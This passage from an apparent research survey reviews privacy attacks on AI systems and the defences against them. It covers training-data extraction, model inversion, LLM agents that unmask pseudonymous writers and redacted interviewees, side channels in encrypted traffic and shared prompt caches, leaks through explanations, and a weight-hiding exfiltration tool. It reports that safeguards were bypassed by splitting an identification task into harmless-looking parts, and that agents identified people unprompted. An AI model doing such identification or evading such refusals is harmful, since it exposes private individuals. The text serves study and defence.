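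Recovered text may be less public than it looks, because researchers can recognise a passage as training data only if they have a copy to compare it with. For commercial models, that copy usually comes from the web. If ChatGPT had output a private letter, researchers would have found no match and counted the letter as invented.

The evidence on personal data is also harder to reconcile with the objection. Nasr and colleagues recovered details of dozens of individuals from ChatGPT, including a person's email signature with contact information. *On the Privacy of LLMs* (2026) reports another experiment, in which researchers gave GPT-J only a blank email header 5,000 times. On average over three runs, the model produced 374 different email addresses that appear in its training data, in emails from the energy company Enron. A US regulator had made those emails public, but that did not make the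 employees who wrote them famous.

A model asked for an email address will almost always write something that looks like one, so the Enron experiment counted only addresses that appear in the training emails. Even a real address isn't proof of memorisation if the prompt makes it easy to guess. Anyone who knows that a company uses the pattern firstname.lastname can work out most of its staff's addresses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) therefore separates details that a model gives after the exact text that precedes them in the training data, after a cue such as the person's name, and after a general request such as one for a list of phone numbers. Details given after a general request are the best evidence of a leak, because the prompt contains nothing about the person.

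Simple tests can also understate the risk. *PII-Scope* (2025) found that more sophisticated attacks with a limited number of queries can recover up to five times as much personal information as single-query attacks suggest. Fine-tuned models leaked more than the originals. Attackers can also extract more than web text. *Extracting alignment data in open models* (2025) describes how researchers got models to output exact or nearly exact copies of many examples from the later training that teaches them to follow instructions.

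Fame therefore helps explain which long works a model can reproduce, but models also reproduce ordinary people's contact details. Most of these experiments collected whatever personal details the model produced. Getting the details of one chosen person is harder, and the ChatGPT results don't show that an attacker could do it reliably.

### Passages that are almost memorised

Chen and Shokri argue that exact-match tests miss most of what a model has partly memorised. These tests take the model's most probable token at every step, so a passage fails if one token is wrong, even when the right token was a close second. Chen and Shokri instead give the model the correct text before each of a passage's last ten tokens and count how many times its top choice is wrong. For a Pythia model with 6.9 billion weights, 10.5% of passages had no wrong tokens, 8.2% had one and 10.6% had two.

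Chen and Shokri call all of the remaining 89.5% "partially memorized". That label is generous, because the group includes passages where all ten tokens were wrong, and a good language model can guess some tokens in text it has never seen. The 10.5% isn't comparable with the earlier estimate of 1%, partly because ten tokens are easier to get right than 50. More than 40% of the code in their sample passed, a far higher share than for ordinary prose.

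They also built an attack to recover the near misses. At each step, it looks at the 20 most probable tokens and compares the probability p from the target model with the probability r from a much smaller reference model, which has probably memorised less:

score = 2p ÷ (1.5r + 0.5)

Suppose a common word has probability p = 0.5 under the target model and r = 0.6 under the reference model, while the word from the training text has p = 0.4 and r = 0.05. The usual method picks the common word. The attack scores the common word 0.71 and the word from the training text 1.39, so it picks the latter, because the target model assigns that word a much higher probability than the reference model does.

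On average, the attack recovered 9.1% of the passages with one wrong token and 0.2% of those with two. The usual method can't produce any of these in a single attempt. However, the attack also got wrong about 13% of the passages that the usual method gets right. These averages imply that it recovers about 10 passages in 100, slightly fewer than the usual method. An attacker who ran both would do a little better, but would need a way to tell which answer was correct. The attack also requires token probabilities and, in these tests, at least 100 tokens of the original text. So passing an exact-match test doesn't make a passage safe, though the extra danger from this attack is small.

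### From membership tests to recovered records

Chen and Shokri use membership inference to guide extraction one token at a time. In principle, an attacker could also use it to recover whole records, by running a membership test on every possible record and keeping the ones the test flags. *A Theoretical Reduction From Membership Inference to Reconstruction Attacks Against Learners* (Levi and Dagan, 2026) proves the conditions under which this works.

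Suppose a training set contains n records drawn at random from a list of n²/δ candidates, where δ is a small chance of failure, and a membership test finds at least a share q of the training records with a false-positive rate of at most about δ²/n². Then, with probability of about 1 − δ, every record the test flags is a real training record, and the attacker recovers about qn records on average. False flags are unlikely because their expected number is at most the number of candidates times the false-positive rate, or n²/δ × δ²/n² = δ.

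For 1,000 records and a 1% chance of failure, the list has 100 million candidates, and the test's false-positive rate must be about one in 10 billion. On small photographs, the likelihood-ratio attack reached a true-positive rate of 8.4% at a false-positive rate of 0.1%. A test with those rates would flag 84 real records on this list and about 100,000 false ones.

The theorem also assumes an unusually powerful attacker, who designs the distribution that the training data comes from, can tailor it to the learning algorithm, and has the full list of candidates. Someone attacking a hospital's model has no list that is sure to contain every patient's record.

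A second theorem removes the need to try every candidate by sorting the possible records into a manageable number of categories and working out one candidate for each. It covers stochastic convex optimisation, a family of learning problems in which the error has no misleading local low points. In this setting, any algorithm that learns accurately from every kind of data will let an attacker recover a constant share of its training records for some kind of data. The theorem doesn't cover neural networks, and its proof requires each record to contain a number of values that grows at least as fast as the eighth power of the number of training records, which is 10¹⁶ for 100 records. Levi and Dagan describe their results as worst-case statements, which don't imply that any particular hospital model or chatbot is vulnerable.

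### Model inversion

An attacker can also use a model to infer private facts that the model never outputs as text. In model inversion, the attacker reconstructs private features of a person or of a class of training records. *SoK* (Oksuz, Halimi and Ayday, 2026) classifies inferring a single sensitive attribute as partial model inversion. The two standard examples of model inversion come from Fredrikson and colleagues (2014, 2015).

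The 2014 case involved warfarin, a blood-thinning drug whose safe dose depends partly on a patient's genes. The model predicted a dose from genetic markers and facts such as age and weight. An attacker who knows a patient's actual dose and the other facts can run the model once for each possible genetic variant and see which prediction is closest to the actual dose, allowing for how common each variant is. If the model predicts 35 milligrams a week with one variant and 21 with another, and the patient takes 22, the second variant is much more likely unless it is very rare.

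In the 2015 case, the model recognised faces and returned a probability for each name it was trained on. The attacker started with a person's name and a blank image, then adjusted the pixels step by step to raise the probability of that name. This produced whatever image the model most strongly associated with the name, which could be a blurred but recognisable face, though not a copy of any training photograph.

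The face is revealing because each category in the model is one person, so a typical example of the category looks like that person. The same method applied to a category such as "patients with pneumonia" would produce a composite that might not resemble anyone. Extraction from an image generator, by contrast, can recover individual training images. The researchers who carried out the ChatGPT attack had earlier recovered about 100 training images from Stable Diffusion, out of several million, including a nearly identical copy of a photograph of a person whose name they used as the prompt.

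One way to tell a recovered record from an inference about a group is to ask whether the attack would still work if the developer had left the person's record out of the training data. Stable Diffusion could not have reproduced that photograph without training on a copy of it. The warfarin attack would work almost as well, because it relies on the kind of general link that Shokri and colleagues distinguished from membership inference.

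## How can a language model identify people from anonymous text?

A language model can help identify someone even if its training data contained no record of them. An attacker gives the model text that the person wrote under a pseudonym, or an interview with the names removed. The model infers facts about the person, such as their job and city, and then looks for a known person who matches those facts. Deleting a record from the training data doesn't prevent this, because the attacker supplies the revealing text and can find the names in public sources.

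### From personal traits to a name

Staab, Vero and colleagues (2023) found in *Beyond Memorization* that language models could infer personal attributes such as location, occupation and income from what people write. Neither anonymising the text nor the models' safety training prevented this. The researchers also warned that someone could design a chatbot to draw out personal information through harmless-looking questions.

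A combination of ordinary traits can single a person out, as it did in Sweeney's hospital records. *Large-scale online deanonymization with LLMs* (Lermen, Swanson and colleagues, 2026) gives the invented example of a paediatric nurse in Nelson, British Columbia, who keeps ball pythons, makes mead and plays roller derby. Earlier systems could extract such traits, but a person still had to search for the name by hand, whereas Lermen and colleagues automated the whole process.

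### Four stages of matching

The method follows the same outline as the Netflix attack, comparing one profile with a large set of candidates. In the extract stage, a language model works from ordinary posts instead of a table of ratings. It discards comments that reveal nothing, such as "lol", and summarises the rest as a list of distinctive and lasting traits.

In the search stage, a program converts each summary into an embedding, a list of numbers chosen so that texts with similar meanings have similar numbers. It then finds the candidates whose numbers are closest to the target's. The Netflix attack could only compare ratings of the same film, whereas embeddings can match "paediatric nurse" with "works on a children's ward".

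The Netflix attack could return only the candidate with the best score. In a test on Reddit users, the right candidate had the best score about 60% of the time but was among the top 15 about 80% of the time. In the reason stage, a language model therefore reads the shortlist and chooses the most likely match. In some tests, a more capable model then checks the choice.

In the calibrate stage, the attacker decides which matches are reliable enough to use. Lermen and colleagues either ask the model how confident it is or run a tournament, in which a model sees two proposed matches at a time and picks the more plausible one. The attacker then sets a cut-off and makes no guess about anyone whose match falls below it. The Netflix attack measured reliability differently, by the gap between the two best scores.

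Two experiments show how much the stages contribute. In one, the researchers searched about 89,000 accounts on Hacker News, a technology forum, for the people behind 987 LinkedIn profiles. In the other, they split Reddit users' comments into earlier and later halves, a year apart, and matched 5,000 earlier halves against 10,000 later ones. The table gives recall (the share of people found) at 90% and 99% precision.

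| Method | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 90% precision | LinkedIn to Hacker News, 99% precision | Reddit halves, 90% precision | Reddit halves, 99% precision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adapted Netflix attack | 0.1% | 0.1% | 0.4% | 0.2% |
| Extract and search | 26.3% | 4.4% | 38.3% | 16.0% |
| With reasoning added | 54.2% | 45.1% | 47.8% | 20.3% |
| With a tournament added | not reported | not reported | 67.3% | 38.4% |

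The rise from 0.1% to 45.1% is partly due to a weak baseline. The Netflix attack was designed for film ratings, and the version adapted for job histories reduced each person to 332 yes-or-no attributes. The original method still does well on film ratings. Ko, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *From Weak Cues to Real Identities*, gave it and AI agents the same inexact fragments of Netflix histories, with 1,000 candidates to choose from. With eight known ratings, every method identified more than 97% of people. With two, GPT-5 identified 79%, the original method between 56% and 60%, and Claude 4.5 53%. The main advance is therefore that language models can work from ordinary writing.

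People are also easier to identify when they write more. Lermen and colleagues matched Reddit users' profiles using only the films they discussed. At 90% precision, the attack found 3.1% of users whose two profiles had one film in common and 48.1% of those whose profiles shared ten or more.

### Searching the open web

The four-stage method needs a ready-made set of candidates. Lermen and colleagues also tried an agent, a language model that can run web searches by itself, without giving it any candidates. They chose 338 Hacker News users whose profiles linked to their LinkedIn pages. They summarised each user's posts, removing names, personal websites and account handles but keeping broader details such as universities and hobbies. They then asked the agent to identify the person.

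The agent named 226 people correctly (67%) and 25 wrongly, a precision of 90%, and gave no name for almost all the others. Each attempt cost between $1 and $4. The agent identified a smaller share of people in two small groups of Reddit users. It identified 13 of 25 academics at 72% precision, and 9 of 36 people who had asked for comments on their CVs at 90% precision.

All the Hacker News users had publicly linked their accounts to their real names, so they had little reason to be careful about what they posted. Lermen and colleagues say such profiles are much easier to identify than most pseudonymous accounts. In the main matching experiments, every target had a true match among the candidates, which a real attacker couldn't assume.

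An attack's precision depends on the share of targets that have a match, π. Among those targets, the attack names a share T correctly and a share W wrongly. Among the rest, it gives a name for a share F. Its precision is then πT ÷ (πT + πW + (1 − π)F). If T is 50% and W and F are both 2%, precision is 96% when every target has a match but only 20% when one in 100 does.

Lermen and colleagues calculated that, even if only one target in 10,000 had a match, their attack with a stricter cut-off would still correctly identify at least 9% of the targets who had one, at 90% precision. To reach that precision, the attack could name the wrong person for only about one in a million targets. Their experiment included only 5,000 targets without a match, far too few to measure such a low error rate.

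### The redacted interviews

Interviews that a publisher has tried to anonymise are a more realistic test. In December 2025 the AI company Anthropic published 1,250 interviews with professionals, including 125 scientists, about their use of AI, after redacting some details. In *Agentic LLMs as Powerful Deanonymizers*, Li (2026) found 24 interviews in which scientists mentioned published work and matched six of them to specific publications. Each attempt cost less than 50 cents and took about four minutes. Some of the publications were theses, which have a single author, but a match to a paper with several authors only narrows the search.

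Lermen and colleagues tried their agent on 33 of the scientists, and it proposed 11 names. They rejected two because the interview contradicted the person's academic profile, leaving nine probable matches. They could not fully verify any of them because the participants' identities are not public. Ko and colleagues also matched six scientists, but couldn't tell whether they were the same six Li had found.

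In *AgentDoxx*, Wen and Li (2026) extended the search to all 1,250 interviews. On the first run, the model named an individual with high confidence in 61 cases. In another 60, it found only Anthropic's published dataset. After repeated runs, they kept 43 matches (3.4% of the interviews) in which the model consistently named the same person. Repetition filters out random errors, but a model can still give the same wrong name every time.

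Being identified could hurt these people. Li notes that some had criticised colleagues or admitted doubts about their technical skills, and others had described uses of AI that their institutions might not allow. When Li reported the problem, Anthropic replied that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts, and that the redaction was "an additional courtesy, not a privacy safeguard". Yet the script for the general-workforce interviews included the assurance that answers "won't be personally attributed to you".

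### Tests with known identities

Because confirmed answers were lacking, Wen and Li generated 822 artificial interviews from public facts about real people who had held question-and-answer sessions on Reddit under their own names. They tested 15 combinations of model and settings, and the best five each identified 47% or 48% of the people. For six combinations, keeping only the answers the model marked as high-confidence raised precision from 18–45% to 89–97%. An attacker could therefore discard most wrong names without checking them by hand.

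Professors were the easiest to identify, probably because their employers, research fields and publications are listed online. On average, the models confidently and correctly named 51% of professors but only 6% of actors. Everyone in the test had a public web presence, so the results don't show how easily the models could identify an average person.

Without web search, three open-weight models identified between 15% and 28% of the people from what they had learned in training. *Frontier models need only one text to unmask its human or AI author* (Iyyer, 2026) found that newer models can do this from a single piece of writing. Without web access or a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 55% of about 15,000 anonymous peer reviews that had never been public, all written for a 2020 machine-learning conference. It also gave the correct username for 69% of comments by Reddit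 users with more than 500 posts in the past year.

Accuracy was higher when the model had seen more of the author's other public writing in training. So a model can identify the author of an anonymous text without having memorised that text.

Chatbot users who hide their names face a similar risk. Some send their questions through a proxy, a service that conceals their account and internet address from the model's provider. In *Can Prompt Anonymity Protect Your Identity From LLM Providers?*, Pham, Sheils and colleagues (2026) tested whether a provider could still recognise these users by comparing their questions with earlier conversations from identified accounts. The attack linked at least one conversation to the right person for 50–75% of about 30 programmers who used coding assistants. In a larger collection of general chats, it did so for at most about 10% of users. At these settings,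 it also wrongly matched 10% of people who had no earlier account, too many for a provider to rely on any single match.

An attacker can also start with a name and look for everything connected to it, including anonymous accounts. *Интернет помнит всё, а ИИ знает, где искать. Эпоха цифровой анонимности заканчивается* (Antipov, 2026) reports an experiment in which an AI agent compiled files on about 140 consenting volunteers for roughly $100 each. For seven of the volunteers, the researchers compared the agent with three private detectives, who answered 55% of the questions correctly at an average cost of $284 per investigation. The agent matched that score for $16 and reached 78% for $70. The detectives were at a disadvantage because they could not interview witnesses or visit places.

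Nearly 97% of the volunteers who reviewed their files found at least one mistake. In a closer check of 20 files, about 3% of the statements were false. The agent mistook the Facebook page of one volunteer's cat for the profile of the volunteer's sister. Even so, the low price makes it practical to investigate people when hiring a detective would have cost too much. The price may also matter legally, because the legal test can be which means of identification someone is reasonably likely to use.

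### Refusals and misuse monitoring

Providers can train models to refuse requests to identify people and watch for customers who try. Lermen and colleagues doubt that these measures will stop a determined attacker, because each step of their method looks like ordinary summarising, searching or ranking. Li got past existing safeguards by dividing the task into harmless-looking parts. Refusals may still prevent some direct attempts. In Lermen and colleagues' interview experiment, the agent refused or gave no name in 22 of 33 cases, although in some of these it may have failed to find anyone.

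When Wen and Li told the models not to identify anyone, average accuracy on a sample of 143 interviews fell from 75.1% to 21.6%. Two of the setups stopped identifying people altogether, but Llama 4 Maverick's accuracy rose from 42.7% to 47.6%. In 37% of the cases where a model gave no name, its searches had already found the right one. Models that withheld the name also often described the person in enough detail for someone else to find them.

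An attacker can leave out a privacy instruction, so it mainly helps people who have no wish to identify anyone. These users need it because agents sometimes identify people without being asked. Ko and colleagues gave agents two small tables that shared one person and asked an ordinary business question about the data. Claude 4.5 identified the shared person in 77% of cases. Adding a privacy instruction reduced this to 7% and lowered the model's average score on the business task only from 0.97 to 0.92.

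Refusals and monitoring are unreliable safeguards for open-weight models. Two such models, Kimi K3 and GLM-5.3 Flash, were among the five best performers in Wen and Li's tests.

### Limits on collecting posts

Lermen and colleagues suggest that online platforms limit how fast anyone can download user data, detect automated collection and restrict bulk exports, but they did not test these measures. The measures would probably hinder someone matching tens of thousands of accounts more than an agent looking up one person. They also would not protect posts that others have already copied. Lermen and colleagues took the comments for one of their Reddit experiments from archives that anyone can download.

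### Rewriting the text

Publishers often use software that finds and masks names. In Wen and Li's sample, this lowered the models' average accuracy in identifying people only from 75.1% to 62.0%, and at least one model could still identify the person in 85.3% of the interviews. The clues were mostly in ordinary phrases, such as a job description together with a project and a date. Replacing true details with plausible false ones reduced accuracy to 34.2% but also makes the interviews less useful for research. Some models still named the right person, in outputs that described the resulting contradictions as transcription errors.

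*LLM Anonymization Against Agentic Re-Identification* (Li, Wen and Li, 2026) presents a more selective method called AURA. A model with web search lists the details that could identify the interviewee. AURA then masks the passages containing them, writes several replacements and keeps the version that reveals least. The researchers tested it on 53 of the Anthropic interviews that they had already traced to one person or a small group. To measure usefulness, they paired facts about each interviewee with facts about what that person said, then had another language model judge how many pairs a reader could still recover from the rewritten text.

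| Method | Interviews identified, out of 53 | Usefulness kept |
|---|---|---|
| Masking names | 26–40 | 95.6% |
| Earlier language-model anonymiser | 10–12 | 66.3% |
| AURA | 0–7 | 72.0–76.1% |
| Differentially private rewriting, strictest setting | 0 | 0% |
| Differentially private rewriting, loosest setting | 4–10 | 59.3% |

The ranges for interviews identified cover three attacking models and, for AURA, three versions of the method. Differentially private rewriting replaces words partly at random, which gives a mathematical privacy guarantee for each word but made the text useless at the strictest setting. AURA protected people better than the earlier anonymiser and kept more of the content. It still lost about a quarter of the information and offers no guarantee against stronger future models.

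In Pham and colleagues' study, rewriting chatbot users' conversations did almost nothing to stop an attack from linking them to the same users' earlier conversations. The researchers tried one tool that changes writing style and another that removes names and verbal habits. The attack probably still worked because both tools leave the subject of a conversation largely intact.

### Not publishing the text

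A publisher can avoid these risks by keeping the transcripts private, but then other researchers can't study them. Li asked Anthropic to withdraw the interviews, at least temporarily, and to ask participants for consent again. Anthropic instead clarified in the dataset's description that participants had agreed to the release of their raw transcripts. Withdrawing a dataset does not remove copies that people have already downloaded, and the risk to participants can grow later if, for instance, a scientist who described unfinished research becomes identifiable once their paper on it appears.

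Wen and Li have not released even their artificial interviews. As a compromise, they plan a controlled-access service that would let other researchers run tests without general access to the data. Li and colleagues recommend that publishers who do release transcripts first try to identify the participants with several different models, and that they tell participants about the risk that remains.

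## What can leak about users while a model is answering them?

A person's words can also leak on the way to a model and back. When a patient types a question into a clinic's chatbot, the patient's device encrypts the question and sends it over the local Wi-Fi and the internet provider's network. Anyone watching either network can see when messages pass and how large they are, but can't read them. The clinic may use a relay, a company that resells access to many models and forwards its customers' requests under its own account. The model provider's server then decrypts the question, because an ordinary server can only process readable text. Confidential computing, which uses special hardware to shield data even from the machine's operator, reduces this exposure.

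The server may cache a user's question alongside other customers' questions, in which case response times can reveal something about it. The server sends the answer back in many small messages, sometimes with an explanation of how the model reached its result. Afterwards, the question may remain in logs, saved conversations or an assistant's memory. Any third-party component on the server could also have copied it.

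### What an eavesdropper can infer from encrypted traffic

Chatbots usually stream their answers, sending each token or small group of tokens as soon as the model produces it. Encryption hides what a message contains but adds only a constant amount to its length, so a long word makes a larger message than a short one. The size and timing of the messages are a side channel, which means they reveal information about the encrypted text. In 2024 Weiss and colleagues trained a model to turn message sizes back into text. It reconstructed 29% of commercial assistants' responses and inferred the topic of 55%, according to *From Models to Services* (2026).

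In *Whisper Leak*, a Microsoft study, McDonald and Bar Or (2025) tested whether an eavesdropper could recognise one chosen topic, even when a provider sends several tokens at a time. They sent 100 versions of a question about whether money laundering is legal, each 100 times, to 28 commercial models, along with up to 11,716 unrelated questions. They trained classifiers on the sizes and timing of the encrypted replies and tested them on wordings not used in training. Their score averages precision over all levels of recall, so a perfect classifier gets 100% and guessing gets about 50%. The best classifier scored at least 98% for 13 of the models. For the six most resistant, which included Google's Gemini and Amazon's Nova models, it scored between 71% and 84%.

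Someone monitoring a whole network would see far more unrelated conversations than this, so McDonald and Bar Or projected their results to 10,000 unrelated conversations for each one about money laundering. At that ratio, they projected that an eavesdropper would find 20% of the target conversations with 100% precision for 17 of the 28 models.

The sample is far too small to support that projection. At a recall of 20%, a single false alarm among the 11,716 unrelated questions would have cut the projected precision to 19%. A figure of 100% means only that no false alarm occurred in the test. Microsoft's own *Whisper Leak* (2025) also warns that real performance would depend on actual traffic. But the attack improved with more training data, and an eavesdropper could combine evidence from several conversations by the same person.

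Servers that use speculative decoding leak a further pattern. A fast method predicts several tokens ahead, and the main model keeps those that match its own predictions, so predictable passages arrive in larger groups of tokens. An experiment that Schneier describes in *Side-Channel Attacks Against LLMs* used such patterns to identify which of 50 known prompts a user had sent. Across four decoding schemes, accuracy was between 78% and 100% when the model's answers varied little, and between 24% and 99.6% when they varied more. Random guessing would have been right 2% of the time.

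Traffic can also reveal what a team of AI agents is working on. In *A Large-Scale Benchmark and Risk Assessment of Traffic Analysis Attacks*, Pouryousef, Lopez and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier that distinguished ten kinds of task, such as contract analysis and clinical reasoning, with about 85% accuracy. With traffic from only one agent in the team, accuracy was still 67% to 78%, depending on how the agents were organised. The conditions favoured the attacker, who had examples of every kind of task and knew where each task began and ended. Accuracy fell to 52% when the classifier was trained on teams organised in one way and tested on teams organised in another.

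### Padding, batching and dummy messages

A provider can disguise the pattern by adding random text to each message, sending tokens in batches or inserting dummy messages. These defences were unusually ineffective for GPT-4o mini, where each lowered the score of McDonald and Bar Or's attack by only 3.5 to 4.8 percentage points. For most of the other models they tested, batches of five or more tokens removed most of the risk. Dummy messages don't slow the answer, but they double or triple the traffic.

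OpenAI, xAI, Mistral and Microsoft deployed defences between August and October 2025. Other providers declined to or did not respond. Microsoft believes padding has made the attack on its Azure service impractical, although the attack's score there fell only from 97.5% to 92.9%. An attack can score this high and still be impractical, because precision falls when the topic is rare. In the main experiment, the attack scored 93.4% against the same model without padding, but an eavesdropper who wanted to find 10% of the target conversations would have had a projected precision of 2.3%. The iTnews article *AI providers plug metadata leak that exposed encrypted chat topics* reported no sign that anyone had used the attack outside research.

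Users can partly protect themselves by turning off streaming where the service allows it. A virtual private network (VPN) helps against someone on the same Wi-Fi, but the VPN operator can still observe the traffic.

### How a fast reply reveals someone else's prompt

Many prompts begin with the same text, such as an application's long system prompt. The server can keep the KV cache for that opening and reuse it for the next prompt that begins identically. This saves computation and shortens the wait for the first token. If customers share the cache, someone can send a text and time the reply. A fast one suggests that another customer recently sent a prompt with the same opening. A competitor could use this to check whether a leaked system prompt is genuine, for example. (Someone who could write to the cache, instead of only timing it, might also change the model's answers.)

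In *Auditing Prompt Caching in Language Model APIs* (2025), Gu, Li and colleagues tested 17 commercial providers for shared caches in September and October 2024. One account sent a prompt of 5,000 random letters, then another sent a prompt with the same first 95%. They compared 250 response times for the second account's prompts with 250 for entirely new prompts, and counted a difference only if chance would produce it less than once in 100 million tests. They detected caching at eight providers, seven of which shared a cache among all their customers. At least five providers made changes after Gu and colleagues reported the problem.

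Giving each customer a separate cache doesn't protect those who reach the provider through a relay, because the provider may treat all of the relay's customers as one. *CacheProbe* (Fahey, 2026) tested OpenAI, Groq and Fireworks in late 2025 and found no cache sharing between accounts that used them directly. When the same requests went through the relay OpenRouter under its default settings, caches were shared at all three providers, affecting every tested request at Groq but only 4.8% at OpenAI. Caches were separate again when customers supplied their own provider account details.

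The problem persisted in 2026. Sun, Cai and colleagues (*KeyPooling*, 2026) found that none of five open-source programs for running a relay gave each customer a separate provider account by default. On OpenRouter, they found sharing for 12 of 28 popular closed models, while tests on 11 others were inconclusive. They could detect sharing without timing responses because providers often report how many tokens came from the cache so that customers can check their bills.

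### From confirming a text to reading one

Checking whether someone sent a known text is much easier than recovering an unknown one. An attacker could in principle recover a text one token at a time, by trying every possible next token and keeping the one that produces a cache hit, but Gu and colleagues could not make this work in practice. One wrong token throws off every guess after it, and the cache stores each guess, so a repeated guess may be fast only because the attacker already tried it.

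Sun and colleagues later solved the second problem by running the same guesses against a comparison text that the victim had never sent. On one commercial route, they recovered eight consecutive words that they had planted from another account. The full experiment took 258 requests with only four candidates for each word. With 2,048 candidates, it would have taken 98,370, enough for a provider to notice or block.

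Timing attacks work better in the laboratory because there is less noise. In *Mirage*, Yan and Zhang (2026) ran one on their own server, which handled one request at a time. The attack identified the first token of a hidden private detail from 467 candidates in 92.4% of cases on a model with 14 billion weights, but in 6.2% on a model with 1.8 billion. Larger models take longer to process a prompt, so the time saved when the start of the prompt is already cached is easier to detect.

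Some services also store whole answers and return them to anyone who asks a sufficiently similar question, so an attacker doesn't need the exact wording of an earlier question. In Yan and Zhang's tests, an attacker could tell 99% of the time whether someone had asked about a particular medical topic, compared with 50% for guessing.

### The price of separate caches

Giving each user a separate cache stops these leaks between users. Gu and colleagues expected this to preserve much of the benefit of caching, since different people rarely send prompts with long identical openings. Prompts from AI agents are more likely to share long openings. Sun and colleagues checked 17 publicly available openings that coding agents put before every request, and all were more than 1,000 tokens long. With separate caches, the server must process the same opening again for each customer. The amount of extra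 processing depends heavily on whether customers can still share a cache for the public part of their prompts.

| Measure | Cost |
|---|---|
| Separate caches for everything | Median wait for the first token 44–46% longer on a 14-billion-weight model (Yan and Zhang); prompts 2.29 to 3.14 times as expensive in a model of agent use (Sun and colleagues) |
| Shared cache for approved public openings, separate caches after that | Prompts 1.7–2.5% more expensive in the same model (Sun and colleagues) |
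| Shared cache, with delayed replies to anyone who appears to be probing | Almost no extra wait for ordinary public prompts; about 420 milliseconds instead of 150 during an attack (Yan and Zhang) |

Sharing only the public openings looks like the best compromise for agents, provided that the operator never marks private text as public. A relay can't always do this alone. Anthropic, for example, limits an organisation to 100 separately cached workspaces, so a relay with more than 100 customers must put some of them in the same workspace. Sun and colleagues also had a relay attach a secret label to each customer's requests, which stopped the sharing in a small test with OpenAI. However, OpenAI documents the field used for the label as a way to sort requests and doesn't promise that it keeps customers apart.

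The delaying method relies on the fact that an attacker has to try many continuations of the same opening, which ordinary users seldom do in quick succession. After the first new continuation of a sensitive opening, the server makes further replies as slow as uncached ones. This reduced the success of three published attacks to 0.4% or less. But the server counts each logged-in user's attempts separately, so an attacker with many verified accounts might get one undelayed guess from each.

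### Explanations that reveal the input

Some services return an explanation with each prediction, such as how much each fact in a loan application raised or lowered the score. This explanation can leak information about the applicant even if the model memorised nothing, because the explanation depends on the applicant's own data.

The simplest case is a score that adds up weighted facts about an applicant. A common kind of explanation, the Shapley value, gives each fact a contribution φ = w(x − m), where x is the applicant's value, m is the average value and w is the weight. Anyone who knows w and m can recover x from φ, since x = m + φ/w. Suppose the score rises by 0.5 points for every $1,000 of income and the average income is $40,000. If the explanation shows that income lowered the score by 6 points, the applicant earns $28,000.

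Oksuz and colleagues reviewed 25 attacks that use explanations, including one that extends this idea to more complicated models. The attacker submits invented applications, learns how the explanations relate to the inputs, and reconstructs facts about another customer from that customer's report. Researchers demonstrated this attack on services from Google, Microsoft and IBM. In image models, a heat map of the areas that influenced a prediction can similarly help an attacker rebuild the picture.

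The attacker needs the other person's report, which might come from a leak, an intercepted message or a post by the person it describes. Limiting queries doesn't protect a report the attacker already has, so an operator should guard it as carefully as the application itself. Leaving a sensitive fact out of the report may not hide it, because related facts can reveal it. Turning explanations off helps, but an attacker can sometimes build a substitute from the predictions alone. Other defences make explanations less detailed or less exact. In one set of tests on image models, these defences reduced leaks about who was in the training data by 46.5% to 95% and made the explanations at most 3.3% less useful on average. The tests did not measure how well the defences prevent someone from reconstructing an input.

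### Components that smuggle data out

Developers build AI systems largely from other people's open-source code, and a malicious component can copy whatever data passes through it. Organisations with sensitive records often block outgoing connections, so the component also needs a way to get the data out. *Don't Trust the AI Ecosystem* (Kim, Takahashi and colleagues, 2026) showed that the model itself can carry the data out.

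The GradLock attack hides in a training tool that looks like an ordinary convenience. At the start of training, it writes some of the training data into selected weights and prevents training from changing them. The other weights adjust to compensate, so the finished model still performs its task. Once an organisation releases the model, the attacker can read the data from the weights in under a second. The recovered images were nearly identical to the originals, even after common steps such as compressing or fine-tuning the model.

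GradLock steals training data rather than live questions, but it could expose users if a company trains on their past conversations. In a trial by Kim and colleagues, 93.3% of participants failed to notice the malicious code, so a quick read of a new tool is poor protection. The attack assumes that nobody monitors how the weights change during training. A developer who monitored them might notice a group of weights that never changes. Developers could also use only tools that specialists have reviewed. Secure facilities that inspect files before release would need to consider that a model's weights may contain raw data.

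### Saved conversations and agent memory

Services often keep conversations so that users can return to them. Some assistants also write notes about a user and add them to later prompts, so a diagnosis mentioned once may reach the server again months later, attached to an unrelated question. Sun and colleagues therefore treat an agent's memory as private by default when deciding which text customers may share in a cache.

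Running a model on one's own machines doesn't remove the risk of leaks if several people share the server. *The Illusion of Local Privacy* (2026) examines llama-server, a program for running open-weight models, which can save the processed state of a conversation and reload it later. The study tested whether one logged-in user could access another's conversation by loading the saved state, having the model reveal its contents or timing the shared cache. It classifies the loading of another user's state as a missing authorisation check. The server must check that a saved conversation belongs to the user loading it, as well as checking that user's password.

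An operator can add that check or run a separate server for each user, though separate servers use more memory. Deleting logs, saved states and old notes promptly limits what an intruder can find, but users lose some of the history that made the assistant convenient.

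## Which measures stop a model from giving up its training data?

To protect training records, developers can remove personal details and repeated passages from the data before training. During training, they can limit how much any one record changes the weights. After release, they can filter the model's answers, restrict queries or try to remove a record's influence from the model. Once anyone can download the weights, only measures that changed the data or the weights still protect the records.

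### Removing personal details

Scrubbing software finds and hides personal details in training text, using a model trained to tag names, places, dates and similar items. *LLM-PBE* (2024) describes masking a tagged item with a label such as "[NAME]" or swapping it for a random alternative, so that "Mike" becomes "John".

Furukawa and Oprea (2026), in *Reconstruction of Personally Identifiable Information from Proprietary Data in Supervised Fine-Tuned Models*, tested Presidio, Microsoft's widely used open-source scrubber. They inserted invented personal details into chatbot conversations about medical and legal problems, then ran Presidio on them. The results were the same for the medical and legal conversations.

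| Kind of detail | Share that the scrubber masked | Share of its masks that were correct |
|---|---|---|
| Email addresses | 100% | 100% |
| Names | 100% | 69% |
| Locations | 62% | 56% |
| Dates | 100% | 13% |

Email addresses have a regular format, so they are easy to find. Locations can be cities, streets or full addresses, and the scrubber missed more than a third of them. It caught every date, but also masked medication quantities and ZIP codes, which look like dates.

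Wrong masks make the model less useful. After fine-tuning on the scrubbed conversations, the model sometimes wrote a label instead of a detail the user had just supplied, for example when drafting an email to the user's doctor. Only 64.3% of its answers to such medical requests and 84.8% of those to legal ones were free of stray labels. The model fine-tuned on the original text made no such errors.

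Better detectors may reduce both kinds of error. In April 2026 OpenAI released Privacy Filter, a small open-weight model for finding and masking personal details. But even a perfect detector of names and addresses would leave in the ordinary facts that revealed people's identities in the redacted interviews.

### Removing duplicates

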